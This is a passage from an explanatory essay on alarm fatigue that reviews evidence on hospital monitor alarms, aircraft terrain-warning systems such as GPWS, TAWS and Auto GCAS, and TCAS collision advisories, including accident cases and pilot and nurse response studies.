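Reviews support the claim that most alarms need no action, but not the exact range. In the studies in the *Systematic Review*, the actionable share ranged from under 1 per cent to 36 per cent and was highest on adult wards. AACN's *Most Alarms Are Not Clinically Relevant* describes another review, of intensive care studies from 1986 to 2015, most of which found that 5 to 13 per cent of alarms were clinically relevant. Definitions varied too much for either review to give a single figure. The general claim is well supported almost everywhere, while the 99 per cent figure holds for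 some wards and alarm types.

### Deaths after missed alarms

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 lost a bodily function permanently, and five needed additional care or a longer stay. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarm signals in 36 of the events. Other contributing factors were an absent or inadequate alarm system (30), alarms that staff could not hear in all areas (25) and improper settings (21). The counts add up to more than 98 because an event can have several contributing factors.

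One of the deaths the alert describes took place in the summer of 2010. A 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling tree branch. His heart rate rose rapidly and his blood oxygen fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded only after about an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then lack of oxygen had caused irreversible brain damage, and several days later the hospital withdrew life support.

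The staff did come when the critical alarm sounded, so they were evidently still able to respond. They may have learned that heart rate and oxygen alarms usually mean little. They may equally have been busy with another patient or unable to hear the quieter alarms. The published summary is consistent with all three explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

In another death in 2010, no one working on the unit recalled hearing a patient's repeated low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Federal investigators treated this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But staff would also have no memory of the alarms if somebody had turned the volume down. Reviews of death reports suggest that this was common. According to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Alarm Fatigue Plagues Hospitals* (2011), nurses had often set the volume low to spare staff and families the noise.

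Such reports show that staff bypass monitors and that patients sometimes die afterwards, but not how often a bypass causes a death. Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns in its own alert against drawing conclusions about frequency or trends. Nobody reports the far more common cases in which a nurse silences an alarm and the patient is fine, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate. An investigator who knows that a patient died may also see alarm fatigue in behaviour that would otherwise seem reasonable.

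Alarm fatigue plays a smaller part in a detailed classification of deaths than in the Joint Commission's account, which calls it the most common contributing factor. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory classified 35 deaths related to monitoring between June 2004 and December 2010. Staff had not connected the equipment in 14 cases, responded inadequately to alarms in six, and silenced alarms in four. The nurses' association counts nine of the 35, or about a quarter, as involving alarm fatigue.

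### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Bonafide and colleagues studied whether needless alarms slow nurses down by putting up to six cameras in each patient's room at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. For the 2015 study, they filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, totaling 210 hours, and recorded 5,070 alarms. For potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They then compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

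| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: model | Ward: median | Ward: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

People usually quote the response times from the statistical model, which rise steadily with alarm exposure in both places. In the raw ward figures, the median response hardly changed and was shortest after 80 or more alarms. The model's increase comes from the slowest responses. After few alarms, nurses had answered three-quarters of the next ones within 18 minutes, but after 80 or more, this took 58 minutes.

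The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A child whose monitor alarms 80 times in two hours may keep a nurse busy, or the nurse may have checked several times and correctly concluded that the child is well. Being filmed may also have made the nurses faster, and four of them said it did.

A larger study at the same hospital, which filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children, did not confirm the link. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) found that under 1 per cent of alarms were actionable and that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response time depended on how long the nurse had been working, how ill the patient was and how many patients the nurse had.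 The number of recent non-actionable alarms made no significant difference. Nurses answered the 50 alarms the researchers deemed critical in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017).

This result fits rational discounting better than the idea that each needless alarm wears a nurse down a little further. A nurse who has worked for years where one alarm in a hundred matters will learn almost nothing from another 80 in an afternoon, but still has good reason to run when the signal indicates a lethal rhythm. Comparing two-hour periods on the same ward would not reveal a long-term effect of this kind, because every nurse there has already learned to wait. Testing for it would require comparing wards whose alarms differ in PPV, or following nurses after the PPV improves.

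Evidence from adults also suggests that the number of alarms may matter more than how many are false. The *Systematic Review* describes a surgical ward study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013), in which nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45 seconds for those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms had no detectable effect. The 13-second difference is small compared with the delays in Philadelphia.

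Nurses do not answer urgent alarms reliably on every ward. In a study of a children's ward by Varpio and colleagues (2012), covered in the same review, 41 per cent of crisis alarms got no response within a minute. But a patient may still get help when one nurse responds late. In *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, McLoone, McNamara, Jennings and colleagues (2023) simulated critical low-oxygen alarms on children's wards and found several backups, including second notifications and colleagues who stepped in.

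### Fewer alarms

Hospitals can quickly reduce the number of alarms by widening the limits that trigger them, but staff may then learn of real problems later. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial from 1997, led by Rheineck-Leyssius, among patients recovering from anaesthesia. The *Systematic Review* reports that lowering the oxygen limit from 90 to 85 per cent cut alarms by 61 per cent. But 6 per cent of patients then had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2 per cent under the stricter limit. The researchers calculated that delaying alarms by 15 seconds would have removed a similar number, but staff would then learn later of a sudden, severe fall in oxygen.

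Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire had better results after it began monitoring every patient on an orthopaedic unit in 2008. It used wide alarm limits and delays so that alarms sounded only when a patient might need rescuing. Alarms averaged four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. These results show that a monitor can be useful without alarming every few minutes, but they do not prove that wide limits are safer than narrow ones, because the hospital also introduced continuous monitoring of all patients on the unit.

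Fresh electrodes do not reduce the protection that monitors give patients. On one set of cardiac units, changing electrodes daily was associated with 46 per cent fewer alarms per bed, and in a randomised trial disposable wires reduced alarms for failed or missing leads by 29 per cent. The UCSF findings suggest that these measures will reduce false arrhythmia alarms less, because most of those occurred with a good signal.

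Individual settings take more work. Dandoy and colleagues (2014) combined individual settings with daily electrode changes and prompt removal of monitors from children who no longer needed them. Alarms on their ward fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day, with no missed emergencies. A later randomised trial on eight wards in Philadelphia showed how hard this is at scale. Staff discussed the patients with the most alarms at daily safety meetings, and those patients had 97 fewer alarms a day than patients who were not discussed. No cardiac arrest or emergency call resulted. But the overall alarm rate on the wards did not improve, because staff discussed less than one patient per ward per day while new patients kept arriving.

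Some remedies officially adopt the kinds of changes that tired staff make on their own. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit where the project team turned off the alarms for pauses, missed beats and atrial fibrillation, delayed the oxygen alarm by 10 seconds and lowered the volume of medium-priority alarms. Unlike an improvised bypass, these changes were on record and applied to every bed. Even with a standard training session, they did not do enough to relieve alarm fatigue.

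Recent work leans towards software that helps nurses choose alarm settings. In 2014, Drew and colleagues proposed that monitors should detect repeated alarms and prompt the nurse to adjust the limit. Philips (2026) reports that its product of this kind shortened alarms for heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure by 8 to 13 per cent but did not change oxygen alarms. The hospital group Wellstar reports a much larger reduction, 58 per cent of non-actionable alarms in intensive care, in an account of its own pilot, *CalmWave's pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms*. A hospital cannot tell from a lower alarm count alone whether the software also suppressed alarms that mattered.

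Many alarms could still be removed. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers infer that many were unwarranted. That is plausible, but some alarms may have been short because a nurse intervened, and the 12 cardiac arrests at UCSF are a reminder that half a minute can matter.

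The main reason for removing some alarms is to help staff respond better to those that remain, but few of these projects measured whether they did. Philips says the share of nurses who reported missing urgent alarms fell from 43.9 to 25.0 per cent, but this relies on the nurses' own recollection. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39 per cent of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and 47 per cent afterwards. They still silenced, ignored, delayed or deactivated more than half without finding the cause.

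Making alarms easier to check may help more. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a smartwatch that lets nurses assess an alarm without walking to the bed. With the watch, their median response time fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes for actionable alarms and from 3.6 to 1.6 minutes for non-actionable ones. The faster response to non-actionable alarms is roughly what one would expect from the laboratory experiments when people can check an alarm easily.

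## Ground proximity warnings in aircraft

A pilot in cloud may have less than half a minute to respond to a terrain warning, and cannot check it by looking outside the way a nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient. These warnings exist to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unaware of the danger flies a working aircraft into a hill, the sea or the ground short of a runway. The Korean Air crash at Guam was one such accident. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*, a manual that an international task force wrote in the 1990s, these accidents had killed more than 9,000 people since commercial jet travel began.

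### Inferring danger from the ground below

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) grew out of an idea from Scandinavian Airlines System in the early 1970s and relied on instruments that airliners already carried. One of them, the radio altimeter, measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it. The system calculated how fast that height was shrinking, known as the closure rate, and warned the crew when the rate was too high for the remaining height.

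Suppose an aircraft flies level at 200 knots, or about 340 feet a second, over ground that rises one foot for every ten feet travelled. The gap closes at about 34 feet a second, so an aircraft that starts 1,000 feet above the ground will hit the hill in about 30 seconds if the slope continues. If the hill levels off 400 feet below the aircraft, the flight is safe, but the radio altimeter gives the same readings for the first 18 seconds. Using only these readings, a system that warns of the collision within those 18 seconds must also give a false alarm when the hill levels off.

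A system that waited for a smaller gap between the aircraft and the ground would avoid the nuisance warning, but would leave less time to climb when the danger is real. Waiting does not help at a cliff either, because the height beneath the aircraft hardly changes until the aircraft is over the cliff or has hit it. According to a US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a system of this kind gives little or no warning of a sheer wall unless the ground rises gradually before it.

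The warning system had a second gap during landings. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so the designers made the low-height warning switch off once the crew had set the aircraft up to land. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) explains that the system still detected an unusually fast descent. It also detected an aircraft sinking below the radio beam that guides it to the runway, if the airport had such a beam and the crew had tuned to it. Without that beam signal, a crew could descend steadily into the ground short of the runway and get no warning.

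### Fewer collisions despite the false warnings

The FAA at first doubted that the system would do much good. Late in 1974, a Boeing 727 approaching Dulles Airport near Washington struck a hill, killing more than 90 people. The FAA then required GPWS on all large jet and turboprop airliners by the end of 1975. Collisions with terrain fell sharply. The Flight Safety Foundation's manual gives the US drop as from eight a year to one every two years in some passages, and to one every five years in another. Regional airlines, which did not have to fit the system, continued to lose about three aircraft a year.

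Better radar, runway lighting and landing aids arrived in the same period and account for some of the improvement. But by the mid-1990s fewer than 5 per cent of the world's airliners lacked GPWS, and those aircraft had nearly half of the collisions, roughly 19 times the rate of the equipped aircraft. They may also have flown to worse airports with less well-trained crews, though a gap that large is hard to explain by those differences alone.

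Pilots distrusted the early ground proximity warning systems. Manufacturers had rushed the first version, the Mark I, to meet a deadline, and it gave a pull-up warning about once in every 750 flights. In late 1975 the US airlines' association predicted that "pilots will quickly lose confidence in this system". In a survey soon after the system became compulsory, 83 per cent of pilots said they were worried about false or nuisance warnings. Some feared that they would hit another aircraft during a needless climb, and others that they would one day ignore a true warning.

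Later versions of the system gave fewer and earlier warnings. By the 1990s, short-haul airlines had about one pull-up warning in 5,000 flights and long-haul airlines had one in 7,000. The longest warning times had risen to almost 30 seconds, compared with as little as five on the Mark I. When a Boeing 707 hit a mountain in the Azores in 1989, its Mark I had sounded 6.5 seconds before impact, whereas the newest version would have given 27.5 seconds of warning.

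*The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) reviewed US accident data and pilots' reports and concluded that GPWS and radar-based systems like the one at Guam had greatly reduced accidents. It found no evidence that false or nuisance alarms had caused any accidents, and the Flight Safety Foundation's manual repeated this finding in the 1990s.

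That finding is narrower than it sounds. Investigators would probably notice if a needless warning caused an accident directly, for instance by making a crew climb into another aircraft. But needless warnings can also teach pilots to disregard a true warning years later, and crews who do so rarely survive to explain why. The same manual attributes many collisions to crews who failed to respond properly to valid warnings, and suggests that the system's record of unreliability still affected their responses.

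Accident investigations do not settle whether crews respond poorly to warnings because they distrust them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority examined 17 fatal collisions with high ground between 1976 and 1981. In four of them, the aircraft had a working GPWS. One crew reacted promptly and correctly but had only six seconds. Another had 27 seconds, added power and made a level turn when they needed to climb. A third, with 13 seconds, stopped descending but flew level until a wing clipped a mountaintop. Too little is known about the warnings in the fourth case to judge the crew's response. The second and third crews did not ignore the warning, but they may have only half believed it, or they may not have been drilled in the full climb.

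Two other aircraft in that group carried a GPWS that their airlines had deliberately disabled. The airlines did this because other aircraft in the same fleets had no GPWS and they wanted all their aircraft to be alike, not because of false alarms.

### Adding a map

In the 1990s, Don Bateman and colleagues at the manufacturer now called Honeywell developed a system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. Regulators call such a system a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). It projects the flight path forward and to the sides, and typically gives a caution about 60 seconds before the path meets the ground, then a warning if the crew does nothing. In the example above, the map shows which of the two hills levels off. A committee of the standards body RTCA (2015) therefore treated the old closure-rate alert as a backup to the forward-looking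 ones.

In signal detection theory, the map increases d', so the system can catch more dangers while giving fewer false alarms. But the map also creates new errors. If it lacks a runway, the system treats a normal landing there as a descent into open country. If the system has the wrong position or altitude, it compares the flight path with the wrong terrain. Conference slides from the UK Flight Safety Committee (2009) break down TAWS warnings by cause. Database errors caused 62.3 per cent, the flight management computer 16.4 per cent and wrong altitudes 13.8 per cent, while only 2.5 per cent of warnings were valid. Missing runways made up nearly half of the database errors.

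Most of these faults are cheap to fix. Bateman reported in *Indispensable Upgrades* (2008) that aircraft with current software, a current database and a direct satellite position had less than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights. More than half of the 18,000 large jets with Honeywell's system had no direct satellite position. Many airlines had never updated the database, although FlightGlobal reports that Honeywell supplied the updates free. Bateman worked for Honeywell and had reason to blame its customers, but the breakdown of unwanted alerts by cause supports his explanation.

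The same neglect can prevent a true warning. In 2006 a Mexicana Airbus approaching Zacatecas, Mexico, hit power lines without any alert. Older software stopped issuing warnings once an aircraft was about a nautical mile from the runway, because its designers had no other way to tell a landing from a crash. Bateman estimated that current software and a satellite position would have given the crew more than 30 seconds of warning.

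### Twelve genuine warnings in Britain

International studies had found that crews do not always react at once to a hard warning, the command to pull up. The UK Civil Aviation Authority checked whether this was true of British crews by examining recorded flight data from April 2005 to March 2006, covering 37 per cent of flights. Its *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007) reports 54 hard warnings, 12 of them genuine. In all 12 cases the crew reacted well within the expected time.

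The regulator also calculated, from incident reports and flight data, that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones. The flight data alone contained 42 false and nuisance warnings and 12 genuine ones, a ratio of three and a half to one. The positive predictive value was therefore between one in eight and one in five, lower than in the Bliss experiment, where students answered only about a quarter of the alarms. If pilots had behaved like those students, they would have left most of the 12 genuine warnings unanswered.

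This counts against the simplest version of the cry-wolf claim, that people stop responding whenever most alarms are false. Pilots have good reason to respond anyway. A needless climb uses some fuel and requires a second approach, while ignoring a true warning can kill everyone on board. Even if ignoring a true warning were only ten times as bad as climbing needlessly, a pilot should obey any warning with more than a 9 per cent chance of being true.

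But 12 cases is a small sample. If crews failed to react in time to one in five genuine warnings, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of 12 good responses in a row. The pilots had also had little chance to grow tired of the warnings. The regulator estimated that the UK fleet had about 26 hard warnings per million flights. At that rate, a pilot who flew 500 flights a year for 30 years would have about a one-in-three chance of hearing one in service. With the Mark I, the same pilot would have heard about 20. The study therefore shows that pilots can respond well even when few warnings are true, if warnings are very rare. It does not show how they respond when false warnings are frequent.

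In some places, pilots hear ground proximity warnings much more often than average. At Lockhart River in Australia, one approach took aircraft directly over a ridge and could set off warnings even when crews flew it correctly. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, warned that this could condition crews to ignore the warnings to complete the approach.

Rare warnings can also be a problem because an unexpected one can startle a crew, as Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* notes. The UK regulator recommended a simulator exercise in which the pilot flies towards a hill in clear weather and does nothing until the command to pull up. The pilot sees how late the command comes, and that the aircraft still clears the hill if the pilot obeys at once.

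### The Twin Otter in Nepal

On 29 May 2022 a Tara Air Twin Otter left Pokhara in Nepal for the mountain airport of Jomsom. The crew were flying under visual rules, which require pilots to stay clear of cloud, but they ran into cloud. The captain steered towards brighter patches, looking for a way out, until the aircraft hit a mountainside at 4,050 metres, killing all 22 people aboard.

*Accident Investigation of 9N-AET, DHC-6/300* (2022), the official report by Nepal's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, uses data from the aircraft's terrain warning unit. The inhibit had been on for the whole flight. It silenced the forward-looking alerts but left the older GPWS functions working, and the crew heard a GPWS alert about three seconds before impact. When investigators simulated the flight with the inhibit off and the altitude corrected, the unit gave alerts on three occasions, with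 the last series starting about two minutes before the crash. The commission concluded that the crew would have had ample time to avoid the mountain.

The altitude needed correcting because of faults in the installation. The unit should have taken its altitude from the satellite receiver but never received that data, probably because somebody had set the receiver's output to the wrong format. It used air pressure instead. The aircraft's air data computer needed the local pressure setting to convert pressure into altitude, but it had no connection through which pilots could enter one. The altitudes recorded at airports were sometimes far off. Whenever the unit placed the aircraft much too low, it would probably have warned of terrain that was safely below. In the installation test records, the relevant check was marked "not applicable".

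The commission inferred that the crew had stopped trusting the unit because of nuisance alerts. Lacagnina states as fact in *Silenced for Crying Wolf* that the captain disabled the system because of false warnings. That is the most likely explanation, but the commission also found that no pilot had ever reported a nuisance alert from the unit. The crew may have inhibited it out of habit, since flights to Jomsom pass close to high ground anyway. If nuisance alerts were the reason, the switch made the fault easy to tolerate, and the engineers who could have repaired it never heard about it.

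Recreating the simulated flight would have required repairing the system as well as turning the inhibit off. With the inhibit off but the altitude still faulty, the crew might have heard warnings through much of the journey, with no way to tell which were true.

The inhibited unit was only one of the causes, and the commission's statement of probable cause lists the crew's failure to stay on course first. The captain, paired with a junior co-pilot who had little experience of the route, was doing nearly all the cockpit work and disregarded the co-pilot's remark that they had drifted left. The airline had trained its pilots to escape wind shear but had not properly trained them to respond to terrain warnings. Carelessness seems a poor explanation for inhibiting the unit, since the commission describes the captain as a strong advocate of safety and compliance who had hesitated to take off because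 of the weather.

The commission recommended that operators report every nuisance alert and have an independent inspector check the system's configuration after maintenance. It also asked Nepal's regulator to spot-check that crews were not flying with the alerts inhibited.

### Routine inhibition and poor responses

Some pilots in the United States inhibited terrain alerts because the alert threshold did not suit the way they flew. Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* describes Hageland, a carrier whose aircraft could legally fly 500 feet above the ground but whose warning system gave alerts within 700 feet of the ground. Legal flight between those heights set off the alarm, so Hageland's pilots routinely used the inhibit switch. The NTSB concluded that the crew of a flight that crashed had probably done so too.

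After that crash the NTSB asked the FAA to act, and in March 2023 the FAA issued a notice, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. It warns that continuous nuisance alerts can distract pilots, but that routine use of the inhibit switch can make them complacent. It adds that some aircraft hit terrain they might have avoided with the alerts on. The FAA recommended that operators check whether their training covers the switch properly. Training may persuade pilots to turn the alerts back on when the weather worsens, but a legal flight at 600 feet will still trigger nuisance alerts.

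Private and corporate pilots also respond badly when the alerts are on. The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2026) credits terrain warnings with a 98 per cent fall in airline collisions over two decades, but it counts 38 accidents and 114 deaths among business-type aircraft from 2017 to 2025. Richard Meikle, who leads the association's working group on these accidents, said that response rates to warnings were "generally quite poor". Response rates varied little between cloud and clear air, day and night, or mountains and flat land.

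On a clear day, a pilot can check a warning by looking out of the window and may reasonably carry on, but in cloud at night the same pilot should climb at once. Poor responses in both conditions suggest that many pilots do not understand the warnings or have stopped believing them in general. Meikle raised both possibilities, saying that pilots may think they have more time than they do or may not regard the warnings as legitimate. The association gave no response rates and had only begun to survey pilots about their reasons, so it is too early to say how much of the problem comes from false alarms.

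### Taking control at the last moment

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, which makes nuisance warnings much harder to avoid. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that collisions with terrain were the US Air Force's leading cause of lost aircraft, and that pilots quickly learned to ignore the existing warnings or turn them off. Warnings also can't help a pilot who has passed out under high acceleration.

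The Air Force and its partners therefore built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which itself flies the aircraft out of danger. It uses satellite position and a digital terrain map to predict the path of an escape manoeuvre. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the system acts the moment the predicted path touches the terrain. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

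According to NASA (2009), the designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Avoiding interruptions comes before preventing crashes, even though a crash is far worse, because pilots can switch the system off and lose its protection.

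The designers of the Air Force's collision avoidance system had to find out what pilots regard as a nuisance. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a steep dive at 3,000 feet may be more dangerous than level flight at 300 feet. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Air Force used time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

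These flights showed the latest moment at which a pilot would willingly have started to recover. An automatic recovery before that moment is a nuisance. The system then has a short time until even the hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground, which the designers call the nuisance budget. The system can avoid both collisions and nuisance activations if all the errors in the aircraft's position, the map and the predicted path fit within this budget. In a hypothetical budget of 1.5 seconds, an aircraft at 500 knots would cover nearly 1,300 feet. A warning would have to come earlier than an automatic recovery, because the pilot would need time to react.

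Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms did the most to build their trust in the system. The pilots also liked the familiar manoeuvre and the two arrows on the display that move together as the system prepares to act. Test pilots who have helped to develop a system may judge it more favourably than squadron pilots would. But according to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*, NASA's Mark Skoog saw a "complete reversal" of the wider pilot community's early resistance within weeks of the system entering service in September 2014.

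Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had it, and by May of that year it had made four confirmed saves. An Air Force Safety Center spokesman later said it had saved 10 lives and nine aircraft, according to Asia Times. Each save was identified through a review of flight data, and the pilot was often unconscious or disoriented, so it is fairly certain that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The totals do not include needless recoveries in service or flights on which pilots switched the system off.

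The Air Force Research Laboratory says the F-35 has carried the system since 2019. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy was preparing in 2026 to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) that Israel planned to fit it to its F-16s.

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may come to trust the system too much and fly more aggressively, expecting it to save them. The system would also be harder to build for airliners, which cannot pull 5 g. It would have to predict an airliner's path further ahead and begin the escape much earlier, and the larger prediction errors could use up the whole allowance for nuisance activations.

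## Collision avoidance advisories in airliners

Airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. The current generation, TCAS II, is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last defence when controllers and crews have let two aircraft come too close. But most of its alerts come when nobody has made a mistake. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80 per cent of recorded alerts around busy US airports occurred during normal operations. A collision avoidance system has to predict what another crew will do next, whereas a terrain warning system can rely on a map.

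### From transponder reply to instruction

TCAS sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with data such as altitude. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes. It measures distance accurately but direction only roughly, which is one reason it gives only vertical instructions.

Repeated measurements show how fast the range is shrinking. TCAS uses this to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest:

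time to closest approach ≈ range / closing speed

Two aircraft flying head-on at 250 knots each have a closing speed of 500 knots. When they are 3.6 nautical miles apart, they are about 26 seconds from their closest approach. TCAS then calculates how far apart they will be vertically at that moment if each keeps climbing or descending at its current rate. It compares the result with a threshold of 600 feet at altitudes up to about 20,000 feet, and 700 feet from there to 42,000.

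The crew usually receives a traffic advisory first, which prepares them for an instruction and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the threat persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), except near the ground, where a built-in inhibit applies that mattered in the 2025 midair collision in Washington. There are four main kinds:

| Resolution advisory | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|
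| Climb or descend | Reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 2,500 if the advisory strengthens |
| Level off | Reduce the vertical speed to zero |
| Monitor vertical speed | Keep out of a prohibited range of vertical speeds, which usually means changing nothing |
| Maintain vertical speed | Continue the present climb or descent |

Holland and colleagues plotted when TCAS alerts for two aircraft approaching head-on in level flight at around 8,000 feet. About 26 seconds before the aircraft pass, TCAS issues a climb or descend advisory if they are less than 350 feet apart vertically, and a monitor vertical speed advisory if they are between 350 and 600 feet apart.

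TCAS assumes that the pilot will begin to respond within five seconds and change the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. It reassesses the threat every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew does not climb into the other's path.

### Why legal separation triggers alerts

Nearly all airliners fly under instrument rules, and US controllers keep aircraft flying under those rules 1,000 feet above or below one another. They allow only 500 feet between such an aircraft and one flying under visual rules, whose pilot must watch for traffic. Standard cruising altitudes have the same spacing, with instrument flights at whole thousands of feet and visual flights 500 feet higher. An airliner level at 4,000 feet can therefore legally pass a small aircraft at 3,500. TCAS predicts a vertical gap of 500 feet,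 which is below its 600-foot threshold, so it issues an advisory if the aircraft will also pass close enough horizontally.

A gap of 1,000 feet can also trigger an advisory, because TCAS has no data on where a pilot intends to level off. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, or 35 feet a second, towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. It has 500 feet left to climb and will pass under the other aircraft in 26 seconds. If it kept climbing at that rate, it would gain 910 feet by then, leaving a predicted gap of 590 feet. TCAS issues an advisory even though the crew is about to level off where the controller told them to.

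Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, analysed 36,689 advisories recorded by radars around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and southern California in 2008 and 2009. A program sorted the encounters by whether each aircraft was level or levelling off, and by the vertical gap at closest approach. About two thirds of the advisories were linked to 500-foot separation and another 7 per cent to 1,000-foot separation. In the high-altitude airspace where visual flights are banned, none were linked to 500-foot separation, and 71 per cent were linked to aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

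Most of these advisories require little or no manoeuvre. When both aircraft were level and 500 feet apart, 90 per cent of encounters produced only monitor vertical speed advisories. Only about 15 per cent of the advisories linked to either kind of standard separation required the crew to climb or descend. Olszta and Olson suggest that imprecise data caused some of these, because most of the other aircraft reported their altitude only to the nearest 100 feet.

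The designers of TCAS intentionally set the thresholds so that a crew passing level traffic 500 feet above or below would be reminded not to climb or descend into it. If one of the aircraft suddenly changed altitude, the crews would have very little time to react. Olszta and Olson therefore regard these advisories as useful and warn that any attempt to reduce them must consider safety. The advisories are still nuisance alarms, since they don't require the pilot to change the flight path. Whether the reminder is worth the interruption depends partly on whether it makes crews less likely to obey a climb or descend advisory later.

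### How often European pilots follow advisories

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, has tried to measure how well pilots respond to TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder also reports it to radars on the ground. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and compared each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds in with the speed the advisory required. They could not assess "monitor vertical speed" advisories, because the radar messages don't include which speeds were prohibited.

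On this measure, pilots followed only 38 per cent of the advisories and flew the opposite way in 34 per cent. The result alarmed the international associations of pilots and controllers, FlightGlobal reported. But the eight-second test was too strict for many of these cases. About two thirds of the advisories were to level off, and these typically went to aircraft climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute responds exactly as TCAS assumes, taking five seconds to react and then levelling off for three, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute and the pilot fails the test. Delays in the radar data gave some pilots, but not all, up to three extra seconds.

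Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method, which allows for the initial vertical speed, the five-second reaction time and the assumed acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

| Response | Original method, at 8 seconds | Original method, at 12 seconds | Corrected method, at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
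| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| No measurable response | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% |

Nearly all the opposite responses therefore came from pilots who had not yet finished levelling off. Michalski and Drozdowski say that deciding which method is better would require data recorded on board, but they suspect the original method overcounts opposite responses. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, now recommends the corrected method.

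With or without the correction, pilots followed only about a third or fewer of the climb and descend advisories, which usually matter most. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 38 who received a climb or descend advisory, two followed it, 11 responded too weakly, 24 made no measurable response and one went the wrong way.

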